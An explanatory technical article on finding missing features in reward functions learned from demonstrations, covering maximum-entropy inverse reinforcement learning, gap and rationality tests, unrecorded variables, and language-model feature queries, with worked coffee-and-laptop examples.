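# Finding missing features in learned reward models by comparing demonstrations with alternatives

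## Reward features and what it means for one to be missing

A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, and a robot or software agent plans or trains to make that number large. Engineers can write the function by hand, but they often learn it from people by recording how a person does the task and searching for a reward under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. Many learned reward models score behaviour on a short list of measurements, so a consideration that mattered to the person but is not on the list cannot change the score. Researchers in robotics, and more recently people who train language models, look for such gaps by comparing a person's behaviour with the behaviour that the current reward ranks highest.

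Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Its reward measures only the length of the path, and shorter paths score higher. A person has guided the arm through the task several times, going around the laptop every time. On its own, the arm takes the straight line and carries the coffee over the keyboard. The planner has correctly chosen the best path under that reward, but the reward gives the same score to a path over the laptop and an equally long path over bare table. This is a common example in the field. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) opens with a person teaching an arm to keep a cup away from a laptop.

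### Features and the linear reward

A *state* is a description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve. In practice it is a list of numbers. For a simulated version of the coffee task, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 97 numbers per state, covering the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects, along with their rotations. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through while doing the task (21 states in that simulator). A *demonstration* is a recorded example of the behaviour a person wants, here a trajectory the person produced by moving the arm.

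A *feature*, written φ, is a measurable quantity of behaviour on which the reward depends: the distance from the cup to the laptop, say, or the tilt of the cup. Adding up a feature's values over all the states of one trajectory gives its *feature count*, φ(τ). The word "count" misleads a little, because the total is usually not a whole number. For path length it is simply the metres travelled. The reward multiplies each feature count by a weight θ and adds the results:

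R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

This is a *linear* reward, but each feature can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one. The main restriction is the choice of features. Bobu and colleagues point out that this choice limits which rewards an algorithm can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines the features.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its advantage with a car that must cross a city quickly. A system that copies an expert's turns has no basis for choosing a route at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still choose.

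To infer a reward, an algorithm needs some assumption about how rewards give rise to behaviour, and the assumption has to allow for people who are not perfectly consistent. The usual choice is the *maximum-entropy model*, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In it the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

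p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. A trajectory with a reward 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with a reward 3 higher is about 20 times as likely. A person in this model mostly does well, makes small mistakes fairly often and rarely makes large ones.

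The exponential comes out of a derivation. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Among them the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as possible in every other respect, and for an environment without chance events that distribution has exactly this form. (Where chance plays a part, the probabilities of the random transitions multiply in.)

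Fitting then means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the slope that the fitting procedure follows for each weight as the feature count in the demonstrations minus the count expected under the current weights. If the demonstrations stay further from the laptop than the model predicts, the weight on distance goes up. Fitting ends when the two counts match for every feature.

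A made-up example shows what this does when a feature is missing. Suppose the arm has only three routes: straight over the laptop (1.0 metre), a detour round it (1.3 metres), and a winding path that also crosses it (1.6 metres). Every demonstration takes the detour, and path length is the only feature. The fitted weight is zero, because that makes the three routes equally likely and their average length is 1.3 metres, the same as in the demonstrations. The feature counts match perfectly, but the model gives the demonstrated route a probability of only one third. No weight ranks the detour above both other routes, because a negative weight favours the straight route and a positive one favours the winding route. If clearance from the laptop is added as a second feature, with a count of 1 for the detour and 0 for the other two, weights of −1 on length and 3 on clearance give the detour a probability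 of about 91 per cent.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

A reward that fits the demonstrations need not be the one the person had in mind. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every behaviour is optimal under it, including the expert's, so as Gammelli and colleagues note, it passes the basic test that the expert should do at least as well as anyone else. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this degeneracy as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) noted that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Their solution needs demonstrations under different discount factors (rates at which later rewards count for less) or in sufficiently different environments.

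Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight doesn't change the best trajectory, and neither does potential shaping, which adds the change in some score of the state to each step's reward, so that the additions cancel out along the trajectory. But according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many other differences between rewards change the best behaviour, and may do so only in states that no demonstration visited. Those differences are the concern because they can't be detected from the training data.

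The same primer shows that if the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, then a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected feature counts equal the person's earns the same true reward. If the weight vector has length at most 1, counts within a distance ε of the person's give a total reward within ε of the person's. This is why Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could guarantee performance close to the person's even though their algorithm might never recover the person's reward. These results require the list to include every feature the true reward depends on. In the three-route case the true reward depended on clearance, which was not on the list, so a perfect match on path length did not guarantee a similar true reward.

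### Four faults that look alike from outside

At least four faults in the reward can make the arm carry coffee over the laptop, and they need different repairs. An observer cannot tell from one such run which fault is present.

A feature is *missing* when something that matters to the demonstrator is absent from the reward's feature set. The coffee robot, as described so far, has a missing feature because its state includes the laptop's position but no feature uses it. More demonstrations will not help, because the reward has no weight on the laptop's position to adjust.

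A *weakly demonstrated feature* is in the reward's feature set, but the demonstrations do not determine its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and so moves past the laptop at varying distances. The reward includes distance to the laptop, but the data cannot show whether the person was indifferent to it or had too much to attend to at once. It is sensible here to ask for more demonstrations that focus on the laptop.

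A known feature can also have the *wrong weight*. In the three-route case, if the weight on length stays at −1 and clearance gets a weight of 0.2, the detour scores −1.1 and the straight line −1.0. The cup then goes over the laptop even though the reward includes clearance. Any clearance weight above 0.3 would have sent the cup around the laptop, so the fix is to correct the weight, not add a feature. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) shows how many preferences the same features can express: giving each of five features in a mug-carrying task a positive, negative or zero weight produces 242 distinct preferences.

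A feature can also be missing because it depends on a *quantity that was never recorded*. Suppose the demonstrator keeps a full cup far from the laptop but lets a nearly empty one pass closer. The recorded state holds positions and rotations but no liquid level, so no feature computed from it can express the rule. Leaving things out of the state is normal practice. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car whose city-driving software needs position, orientation and velocity but not the workings of the tyres, which a racing team would have to include. Peng and colleagues' instructions for a legged robot that waters plants required any proposed feature to be computable from the positions of the plant, the robot and its arm, plus the arm's rotation. If the deciding quantity was not recorded, someone has to add a sensor or record the task again.

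The literature does not use these names consistently. Peng and colleagues call a feature set "under-specified" if it fails to represent everything relevant to the task, which means a feature is missing. Merker and colleagues use "underspecified" for a feature that is in the set but poorly supervised. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use it the same way in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where they sort candidate features into well-optimised, underspecified and irrelevant ones. Hwang and colleagues apply the word to instructions, such as "stay away" with no mention of what from. The usage varies even though Andreea Bobu co-authored all four papers, so a reader who meets the term has to check whether the feature was in the set at all.

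### Why the raw state does not remove the problem

An obvious response is to drop the feature list. The laptop's position is in the state, so a neural network could take in all 97 numbers and work out for itself which of them matter. Methods of this kind go by the name of deep inverse reinforcement learning, and they do remove the missing feature in a formal sense, because any function of the recorded state is now available. (A quantity that nobody recorded stays out of reach.)

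A flexible network makes the ambiguity above much larger. Bobu and colleagues point out that a single demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop also fits a person who always holds cups upright, or who just likes curved paths. A flexible network can represent all of these explanations and many stranger ones, and ruling them out takes a lot of varied data. If the laptop never moves, for example, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid this corner of the table" fit the demonstrations equally well. With few demonstrations, the network ends up relying on whatever happened to coincide with the person's behaviour.

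Test results support this, at least for small datasets. Peng and colleagues trained a reward on the full state in the simulated coffee task and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (the worst available trajectory) to 1 (the best). When the laptop was the hidden concern and the cup had a new destination, the full-state reward scored 0.40, against 0.37 for picking a trajectory at random. When the laptop was moved, both scored 0.38. Hwang and colleagues used a smaller state of 19 numbers and gave their baseline network a verbal instruction as an extra input. It still needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match a network that was penalised during training for reacting to state elements a language model had marked as irrelevant. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competitor to the raw-state method, and neither shows that the method would fail with plentiful, diverse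 demonstrations, though on a real robot arm a person has to supply each one.

Listing every feature anyone can think of can also produce a wrong reward. A reward with irrelevant features is *over-parameterised*, and those features can gain weight by coincidence. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot arm detouring around a laptop, and an apple lies next to the laptop in every one. Distance to the apple then explains the detours as well as distance to the laptop does, and the fit may split the weight between them. If it does, and the apple is later moved to the far end of the table, the arm will detour around the apple needlessly and pass closer to the laptop than it should. The feature list therefore has to include what the person cared about while staying short enough for a handful of demonstrations to determine the weights.

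### The order of the work

That tension is the reason for adding features one at a time, and only when the demonstrations call for one. The task has five steps:

1. Check whether the current features can explain the demonstrations, by computing the trajectory that the current reward ranks highest and comparing it with what the person did.
2. Ask what separates the two. The trajectory set beside the demonstration is the *alternative*, and a question that shows both and asks which feature distinguishes them is a *contrastive query*. ALGAE, the method of Peng and colleagues, puts this question to a language model.
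3. Add the answer to the feature set, as code that computes the new quantity from the recorded state.
4. Refit all the weights on the same demonstrations, since a new feature can change what the old ones should weigh.
5. Stop if the behaviour that the refitted reward prefers is now close enough to the demonstrations. Otherwise go back to the query with the new best trajectory as the alternative, because a second missing feature may only show up once the first is in place.

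## Checking whether the current features explain the demonstrations

A demonstration nearly always differs from the trajectory that the current reward ranks highest, because a person never moves an arm exactly as a planner would. Most of these differences are not signs of a missing feature, so the first step is to find the ones that no weighting of the current features could explain. The maximum-entropy model is useful for this because it predicts a distribution of trajectories, including ones with small mistakes, and an engineer can compare the demonstrations with that distribution instead of with one ideal path.

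### The derivative test

Suppose an engineer suspects that a particular feature g is missing. Giving it a weight α changes the reward to

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) + α·g(τ)

and α = 0 gives back the current reward. The engineer wants to know whether moving α away from zero would make the demonstrations more probable. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood L: take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each demonstration, and average over all of them. Under the maximum-entropy model it is

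L(θ, α) = θ·φ̄ + α·ḡ − log Z(θ, α)

where φ̄ and ḡ are the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The slope of the second term with respect to α is simply ḡ. Differentiating log Z brings down a factor g(τ) for every trajectory in the sum:

∂ log Z / ∂α = Σ g(τ)·exp(R(τ)) / Z = Σ g(τ)·p(τ) = E[g]

This is the feature count that the model expects. At α = 0, then,

∂L / ∂α = ḡ − E[g]

The slope, which we call the candidate's *gap*, is the candidate's mean in the demonstrations minus its expectation under the current model. The fitting procedure uses the same difference, computed for each known feature, to adjust that feature's weight, but the candidate has no weight yet.

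If the gap is nonzero, giving g a small weight of the same sign makes the demonstrations more probable. If the gap is zero once the known weights are fitted, no weight on g would improve the fit, even with every other weight free to change. This is because fitting the known weights makes their own gaps zero, and L is concave in all the weights together, so a point where every gap is zero is a global maximum.

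The engineer first has to fit the weights on the known features. Otherwise a gap on g may come from a wrong weight, which the engineer would mistake for a missing feature.

### Three paths past a laptop

Suppose a scene has only three possible paths. Each has a length and a nearness to the laptop, which could be the number of recorded states in which the cup is within a set distance of it. Every demonstration takes the middle path, and length is the only feature in the reward.

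| Path | Length | Nearness | Probability, length-only fit | Probability, weights −2 and −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 0.436 | 0.21 |
| Middle (demonstrated) | 11 | 2 | 0.346 | 0.58 |
| Long | 13 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.21 |

The length-only fit chooses the weight θ so that the expected length equals the demonstrated 11. If x stands for e^θ, the probabilities of the three paths are in the ratio 1 : x : x³, and the expected length is 11 when 2x³ = 1, so θ = −(ln 2)/3, or −0.231. The expected nearness under this fit is 0.436 × 4 + 0.346 × 2 = 2.44, but the demonstrated nearness is 2. The gap is therefore −0.44, which means the reward should penalise nearness. With weights of −2 on length and −1.5 on nearness, the paths score −26, −25 and −26, and the probability of the demonstrated path rises from 0.35 to 0.58.

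This required changing both weights. If the length weight stays at −0.231, the best weight for nearness is only −0.173, and the middle path's probability rises only from 0.346 to 0.360. Nearness and length have a correlation of −0.98 in this scene under the length-only model, so a penalty on nearness alone mostly cancels the penalty on length. A small improvement from adding a feature with the other weights frozen is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

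With few demonstrations, a gap can also arise by chance. Once length is fitted, nearness varies little independently of length, with a remaining standard deviation of about 0.32 per demonstration. Over ten demonstrations, chance would produce gaps of around 0.32/√10 = 0.10, and the gap of −0.44 is more than four times that size. After a single demonstration, a gap of that size would be only 1.4 times the chance level, which is very weak evidence.

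No weights fit this scene best. The weights −2 and −1.5 put the middle path's reward 1 above that of the other two paths. Multiplying both weights by 3 raises the lead to 3 and the middle path's probability to 0.91, and multiplying them by 5 raises the probability to 0.99. Scaling the weights up always improves the fit, so an unregularised procedure keeps doing it for as long as it runs. When every demonstration takes the same path, this happens whenever some choice of weights gives that path a strictly higher reward than every alternative. Length alone could not do this, for the same reason as in the earlier three-route case, so its weight stayed finite.

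Only the ratio of the two weights means much here. The middle path scores highest whenever the penalty per unit of nearness is between half and all of the penalty per unit of length. To get definite weights, engineers usually regularise, which means subtracting from L a term that grows with the size of the weights. A term of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights gives weights of about −1.56 for length and −1.11 for nearness, and the demonstrated path then has a probability of 0.52. A squared term has zero slope at α = 0, so the derivative test still applies, though the known features keep small gaps of their own. If the term is instead proportional to the absolute weight, a feature gets a non-zero weight only when its gap exceeds the term's coefficient, which screens out many of the gaps caused by chance.

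### Where the test comes from

Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, derived this slope thirteen years before anyone fitted a maximum-entropy reward to demonstrations. They modelled the spelling of English words using the same exponential form, with strings of characters in place of trajectories. Their model starts with no features, so all strings of a given length are equally likely. The first feature their algorithm added was "this character is a lower-case letter", with a weight of 1.944, which makes a string with a lower-case letter in a given position about seven times as likely as the same string with another kind of character there. The second was two adjacent lower-case letters. The first thousand features included the word endings "ly" and "ing" and a large negative weight (−5.81) on a lower-case letter followed directly by a capital.

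Their algorithm gives every candidate a *gain*, the largest rise in log-likelihood that tuning its weight can produce while all other weights stay frozen:

gain(g) = max over α of ( α·ḡ − log E[exp(α·g)] )

The slope of the bracket at α = 0 is the gap. The algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain, refits all the weights and scores the candidates again. Freezing the other weights while scoring makes it practical to score thousands of candidates at once, using the same set of random samples from the model. Della Pietra and colleagues warned that the gain is only an estimate, since a new feature may require large changes to the other weights. In the three-path scene, for example, the frozen gain for nearness is 0.04, but a full refit can raise the log-likelihood by as much as 1.06.

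Two more points from the 1995 paper apply to learned rewards. First, a model with one feature per training example can reproduce its data almost perfectly and still be useless on anything new, so the paper adds features gradually. Second, its proofs cover cases like the previous example, where the weights grow without bound, because they include limiting distributions that no finite weights can reach. *Efficiently Inducing Features of Conditional Random Fields* (McCallum, 2003) later applied the same principle to models that predict labels from an input, adding combinations of features that would significantly raise the conditional log-likelihood.

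Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues applied the idea to imitation learning in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007). Their method, MMPBoost, uses boosting, which builds a predictor by adding one simple component at a time. As Levine, Popović and Koltun describe it in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), MMPBoost plans the best path under the current reward, with an adjustment that makes the demonstrated path harder to match. It then trains a classifier to tell the states on the planned path from those on the demonstrated one, and adds the classifier as a new feature.

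The link to the derivative test becomes visible when the gap is written as a sum over states:

Σ g(s) · (visits to s in the demonstrations − visits to s that the model expects)

A function that is high on the planner's states and low on the person's has a large negative gap, so training the classifier is a way to search for a feature with a large gap. The difference is that MMPBoost uses only the single best path, while the derivative test averages over the model's whole distribution over paths.

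Levine and colleagues' algorithm, FIRL, starts with a large collection of simple component features and builds new features by combining the relevant ones with logical "and". They compared it with MMPBoost on a simulated highway. FIRL mispredicted 22.9 per cent of the expert's choices, and its feature expectations differed from the expert's by 0.025. MMPBoost scored 27.2 per cent and 0.113, no better than the same method without boosting (27.0 per cent and 0.111), and its driver averaged a speed of only 1.07, compared with the expert's 2.41. They attributed MMPBoost's poor results to the many irrelevant features in the starting set.

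To help MMPBoost, they then started it with one feature they knew to be relevant. The learned driver now matched the expert's average speed exactly, but it still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, and its feature distance was 0.088. A learned driver can therefore match the expert on one average and still drive in a way that is clearly wrong. Levine and colleagues suggested that MMPBoost does worse because it uses only two paths, while FIRL uses the entire state space. FIRL's own designers made this comparison in one environment, but the weakness they describe follows from how MMPBoost builds its features. A year later, the same three researchers dropped the weighted sum in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011), where they learned the reward as a nonlinear function while estimating how relevant each feature was.

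### Looking for a gap without a candidate

The derivative test needs somebody to propose g, and FIRL and MMPBoost need material to build it from. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, showed how a robot can detect a gap with no candidate at all. They added one number to the maximum-entropy model, a rationality β:

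p(τ) = exp(β·θ·φ(τ)) / Z

At β = 0 the person chooses trajectories at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with θ. They took a low β under every possible θ as a sign that the feature set cannot explain the person's choices. Those choices may look nearly random because the person is choosing well according to a feature that the robot lacks.

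β is only meaningful if θ has a fixed length, because doubling θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. With θ restricted to length 1, β measures how large the weights are. In the three-path scene, the length-only fit has β = 0.231. The weights −2 and −1.5 correspond to the direction (−0.8, −0.6) with β = 2.5. The runaway weights in that example correspond to a β that rises without limit, which happens in this model when the features explain the demonstrations perfectly. The value of β still depends on units (measuring length in hundredths of the old unit would divide the 0.231 by 100), so Bobu and colleagues advise setting the alarm threshold with a few simulated trajectories.

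In their experiments, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, across a laptop. The reward had three features: efficiency of motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Summing over every trajectory of a real arm is impossible, so they used a sample of 1,500, each optimised for a random weighting of the known features. They then scored 19 directions for θ at each of nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. A path that serves some other purpose tends to have a lower reward than those samples whichever direction is assumed, so it gets a reasonable probability only when β is low enough that reward hardly matters. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for sampling trajectories this way.

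Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they were told to keep away from the laptop, which the reward could express, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct direction. The paper's highlighted example reached the maximum β of 100. When all twelve were pooled, the estimate of β peaked at about 1 because two people had passed too close to the laptop, but the direction was still correct. When people were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the estimate spread over all 19 directions and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Pooling the twelve demonstrations strengthened that result.

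The group also tested physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. They estimated β by comparing the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. For example, pressing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table. If a push is mostly sideways and the arm ends up only slightly lower, the person was probably trying to change something else. Among twelve more people, β was significantly higher for corrections that the known features could explain.

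In a final study with twelve participants, one version of the robot learned less from a correction when β was low, and another learned equally from all corrections. When people corrected something outside the feature set, the first version ended up closer to the desired behaviour. The two versions did not differ significantly for corrections inside the set. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the first version. It avoided learning the wrong thing but did not learn the missing feature, since β carries no information about what that feature is.

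### What hides a gap and what fakes one

Either test can pass when a feature is missing and fail when none is.

A known feature can mislead the robot if it correlates with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues repeated the instruction to keep the cup away from the body, but with the participants in a different position. Some of the paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. The example shown from that group gave a high β with all the weight on laptop distance, so the robot was confident and wrong. Other participants avoided their bodies by a direct route that ignored the laptop, and the example from that group gave a low β in every direction. The twelve together produced low confidence overall and slightly favored laptop distance.

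The derivative test can fail in the same way. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-path scene had always taken the long path to stay clear of the laptop. The length weight would grow towards plus infinity, the probability of the long path would approach 1, and the expected nearness would approach 0, matching the demonstrations. The gap would disappear, but the learned reward would favour long paths instead of distance from the laptop. The implausible sign of the length weight is a useful warning that a feature may be missing. If the engineer requires the length weight to be zero or negative, the best value is zero, the three paths become equally likely, and nearness shows a gap of −2.

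Often the sign is plausible, as it was with the laptop. The symptom is then that the current features explain some demonstrations given under the same instruction well and others hardly at all. The remedy is a scene in which one feature cannot stand in for the other, for example with the laptop off the table or on the side away from the person. The two body-avoidance experiments are good evidence that this works, because they differed mainly in where the person was, and the laptop could stand in for the body in only one of them.

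**A feature on which both sides agree.** If the model expects the same count that the demonstrations show, the gap is zero however much the person cares. On an open table the most efficient motion may happen to keep the cup level, and then nobody can learn from that scene that spilling matters. Such a feature gives no symptom in the fit. What an engineer can check is whether the candidate's count varies at all among the trajectories that the model considers likely. If it hardly varies, the scene cannot test the feature, and a better one would make the known features pull the other way, for example with a low shelf that the arm can pass most quickly by tipping the cup. (Variation across the demonstrations themselves is the basis of a different test, for weakly demonstrated features.)

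The model's average for a feature can also match the demonstrations by coincidence. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over paths with a nearness of 0, 2 and 4, and the person always chooses 2. Both averages are 2, so nearness has no gap. But the squared difference between nearness and 2 does have a gap, since its average is 2.67 under the model and 0 in the demonstrations. A zero gap therefore rules out a candidate feature only as coded, and the person may still care about the same quantity in another form. The choice of alternative matters partly because a comparison with a single best trajectory, as in the method of Peng and colleagues, can miss a feature on which the two paths happen to agree.

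**Demonstrator error.** In Bobu and colleagues' remaining experiment, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The reward included this feature, summing the distance over all points of the path, so the ideal motion lowers the cup to the table at once and slides it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration gave no clear answer, much as if a feature were missing. With all twelve demonstrations, the estimate settled on the right direction with a reasonably high β.

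Random errors differ between demonstrations, so they average out as more are collected, whereas a missing feature shifts every demonstration the same way. In the three-path scene, the length-only model gives the middle path a probability of 0.35, so ten people would all take it only about once in 40,000 tries. Carelessness about length therefore does not explain ten people all choosing that path. Habits can also make people consistent, however, and Bobu and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The gradual descent could also count as a real preference for smooth motion that the current features express badly. Starting the cup at table height would help separate these explanations. If people then keep it low all the way, the descent was the difficulty, but if they still lift it, something else matters to them.

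Bobu and colleagues tested only simple motion planning with a few features. They expect that with more flexible feature sets, only a large and varied set of demonstrations can show that a feature is missing.

### Considerations that nobody recorded

An unrecorded quantity is a different problem, because no candidate feature can use it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a medical example. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure. Doctors choose treatment A for them and treatment B for everyone else, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Inverse reinforcement learning then produces a reward that favors B, which makes a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes.

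The two tests give opposite results here. A maximum-entropy model reproduces the 25:75 split exactly by giving B a reward 1.1 higher than A. If blood pressure is unrelated to everything in the record, every recorded candidate has a gap of zero, so the derivative test finds nothing. The rationality estimate is modest because the doctors seem to pick the worse treatment one time in four, which an analyst could easily attribute to error.

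Different actions in the same recorded state are the telltale sign of a missing feature, because no rule that uses only the recorded state can match them all. To measure this, Benac and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward to the recorded data and freeze it. They then allow each episode its own small adjustments to the reward, limited to particular regions of the state space, and penalise their total size. Large enough adjustments would make any sequence of actions look optimal, so the useful measure is the smallest total adjustment that explains the actions.

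In three simulated navigation tasks, the learner had only the position, while the expert also knew which way to turn at certain junctions. The ordinary fit matched nearly all of the expert's actions elsewhere but only 59 to 68 per cent at the junctions. The adjustments raised the match at the junctions to at least 97 per cent and were concentrated where the hidden information mattered. They averaged 1.2 and 1.1 in the two tasks with one hidden yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 in the task with two such facts.

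Benac and colleagues also hid variables in real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all recorded variables, the ordinary fit matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments had a size of 5.6. With only the time step, it matched 55 per cent, and the size rose to 13.7. Adding back variables that predict little left the size almost unchanged at 13.6, so the measure responds to relevant information, not just to the number of variables.

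The meaning of the 5.6 is less certain because the method assumes that the clinicians acted close to optimally on what they knew. Honest mistakes and differences of opinion between doctors therefore raise the number just as missing bedside information does. It is best read as the minimum hidden context that would be needed if the experts were right. It also does not identify the missing quantity. The researchers expect the localised adjustments to become hard to learn when a state has many dimensions.

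With a robot, the engineer can check more directly by setting up the scene again. For the full and nearly empty cups described earlier, the engineer can ask for several demonstrations of the same task with each cup, all from the same starting position. If the paths differ consistently between the two cups, the liquid level belongs in the recorded state.

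## Asking what separates a demonstration from an alternative

An engineer who finds that the current features cannot explain the demonstrations still has to find out which feature is missing. The derivative test can judge a candidate, but somebody has to propose one. Peng and colleagues get their candidates from a language model. The first stage of each round of ALGAE runs as follows:

1. A planner computes the trajectory that the current reward ranks highest, in the same scene as the demonstration, with the same start, goal and objects.
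2. A program writes both trajectories into a prompt as raw numbers, time step by time step, and adds a description of the task and the positions of the objects. In most of the experiments it also adds the names of the features already in the reward.
3. The prompt closes with a request for one new feature that explains why the demonstration was better.

In the first prompt, Peng and colleagues use the preferred trajectory in place of the reward's weights, because a language model can interpret a trajectory more easily than a list of coefficients. A second prompt asks for code that computes the feature, and ALGAE then refits the weights.

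*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) presents an earlier system that prompted GPT-3 with samples from two collections of texts and asked for statements that hold more often in one than in the other. ALGAE compares two single trajectories from the same scene, so a different table layout cannot explain why the paths differ.

### What the language model stands in for

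ALGAE is an approximate solution to an optimisation problem. Given a demonstration τ, Peng and colleagues want the feature set φ and the weights θ that are jointly most probable:

θ*, φ* = arg max p(φ, θ | τ)

A feature set could be any list of functions of the state, so nobody can search over φ and θ together. ALGAE alternates between them. In round k it holds the weights at θᵏ and looks for a better feature set:

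φᵏ⁺¹ = arg max over φ of p(φ | θᵏ, τ)

Then it holds the features and refits the weights with the maximum-entropy model. The first step can use this simpler expression because p(φ, θᵏ | τ) equals p(φ | θᵏ, τ) times p(θᵏ | τ), and the second factor is the same for every φ. (A new feature has no entry in θᵏ yet, so the formula guides the search but does not define a calculation that anyone could carry out.)

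The language model takes the place of p(φ | θᵏ, τ). By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how well a reward with the new feature would explain the demonstration and on how likely people are to care about such a feature. An engineer can compute the first part once the feature exists as code. The language model is needed for the second part, because its training text contains a great deal about coffee and laptops. In the earlier case of the apple that always lies beside the laptop, this background knowledge is the only reason to favour the laptop over the apple.

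The formula specifies the most probable feature, but Peng and colleagues describe the answer they get as a sample from the language model's prior. Suppose that over many calls with the same prompt, the answer would be the laptop half the time, the person 30 per cent of the time and the tabletop 20 per cent. A single call would then miss the most frequent answer half the time. Repeating the call would show which answer is most frequent, but this demonstrator may have cared about a different feature. The first stage does not check the answer against the data. ALGAE also never removes a feature, so a wrong answer stays in the set, and the refit can only give it a small weight.

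### How much the prompts settle in advance

Peng and colleagues published one prompt for each of their three test domains: a small maze, a simulated arm carrying coffee, and a legged robot called Spot. Each prompt labels the demonstration as right and the alternative as wrong ("successful" and "failed" in Spot's case), so the language model doesn't have to work out which the person would prefer. By labeling them this way, Peng and colleagues also assume that something is missing. The prompts don't give the model the option to reply that the listed features are sufficient but have the wrong weights, or that the person's hand wobbled.

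*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduced a later method, FLEX, that does allow that reply. A person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't go near the laptop". The prompt for adding a feature instructs the language model to answer "NO NEW FEATURE" if the existing features already cover the correction. Tested on its own, this step failed in 9 of 105 maze trials, counting needless additions, omissions and wrong features. But the typed correction usually named the object that mattered, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often a language model would answer correctly when given a pair of trajectories instead.

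In all three ALGAE prompts, Peng and colleagues ask for a single feature, the most likely one if several are possible, which helps avoid over-parameterising the reward. In the maze and arm prompts, they also ask for a confidence between 0 and 1, but they describe no use for this number in ALGAE.

The tightest restriction is on the form of the answer. In the maze and arm tasks, the feature must be computable in code from the robot's position relative to objects in the scene, and the prompts give "distance to book" as an example. This nearly fixes the answer as a distance, leaving only the object to identify. The maze description allows for three kinds of object besides the goal, so if one of them matters, a random guess among them would be right at least a third of the time.

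For the arm, Peng and colleagues hid one of four preferences: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table, or keeping the cup upright. The prompt lists the positions of the laptop and the person and the height of the tabletop, describes the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and includes a question about how the robot's position and orientation might affect bringing coffee. All four answers are in the prompt in some form, so the query is closer to a multiple-choice question than to an open search.

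The Spot prompt is looser. It allows rotations, nonlinear functions and distances to fixed points in space, as long as the feature is continuous and "semantically sensible for the goal". It also omits the list of known features.

The restrictions are realistic enough, since an engineer usually knows which objects are on the table too. But because of them, the maze and arm results are not evidence that the query would find other kinds of features, such as a speed limit or a rule that applies only while the laptop is open. With so few candidates, an engineer could also code the distance to every object and compare the gaps without a language model. A language model is more useful in a cluttered scene, or when several candidates have similar gaps and only background knowledge can distinguish them.

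Peng and colleagues tested the language model without the trajectories in a baseline called LM-Feature, which gave it only the task and the scene. ALGAE scored higher in every simulated scenario. However, the baseline also prompted the model for all plausible features at once, which produced many irrelevant ones. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of showing the model a contrast from the benefit of adding one feature at a time.

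### Which trajectory to set beside the demonstration

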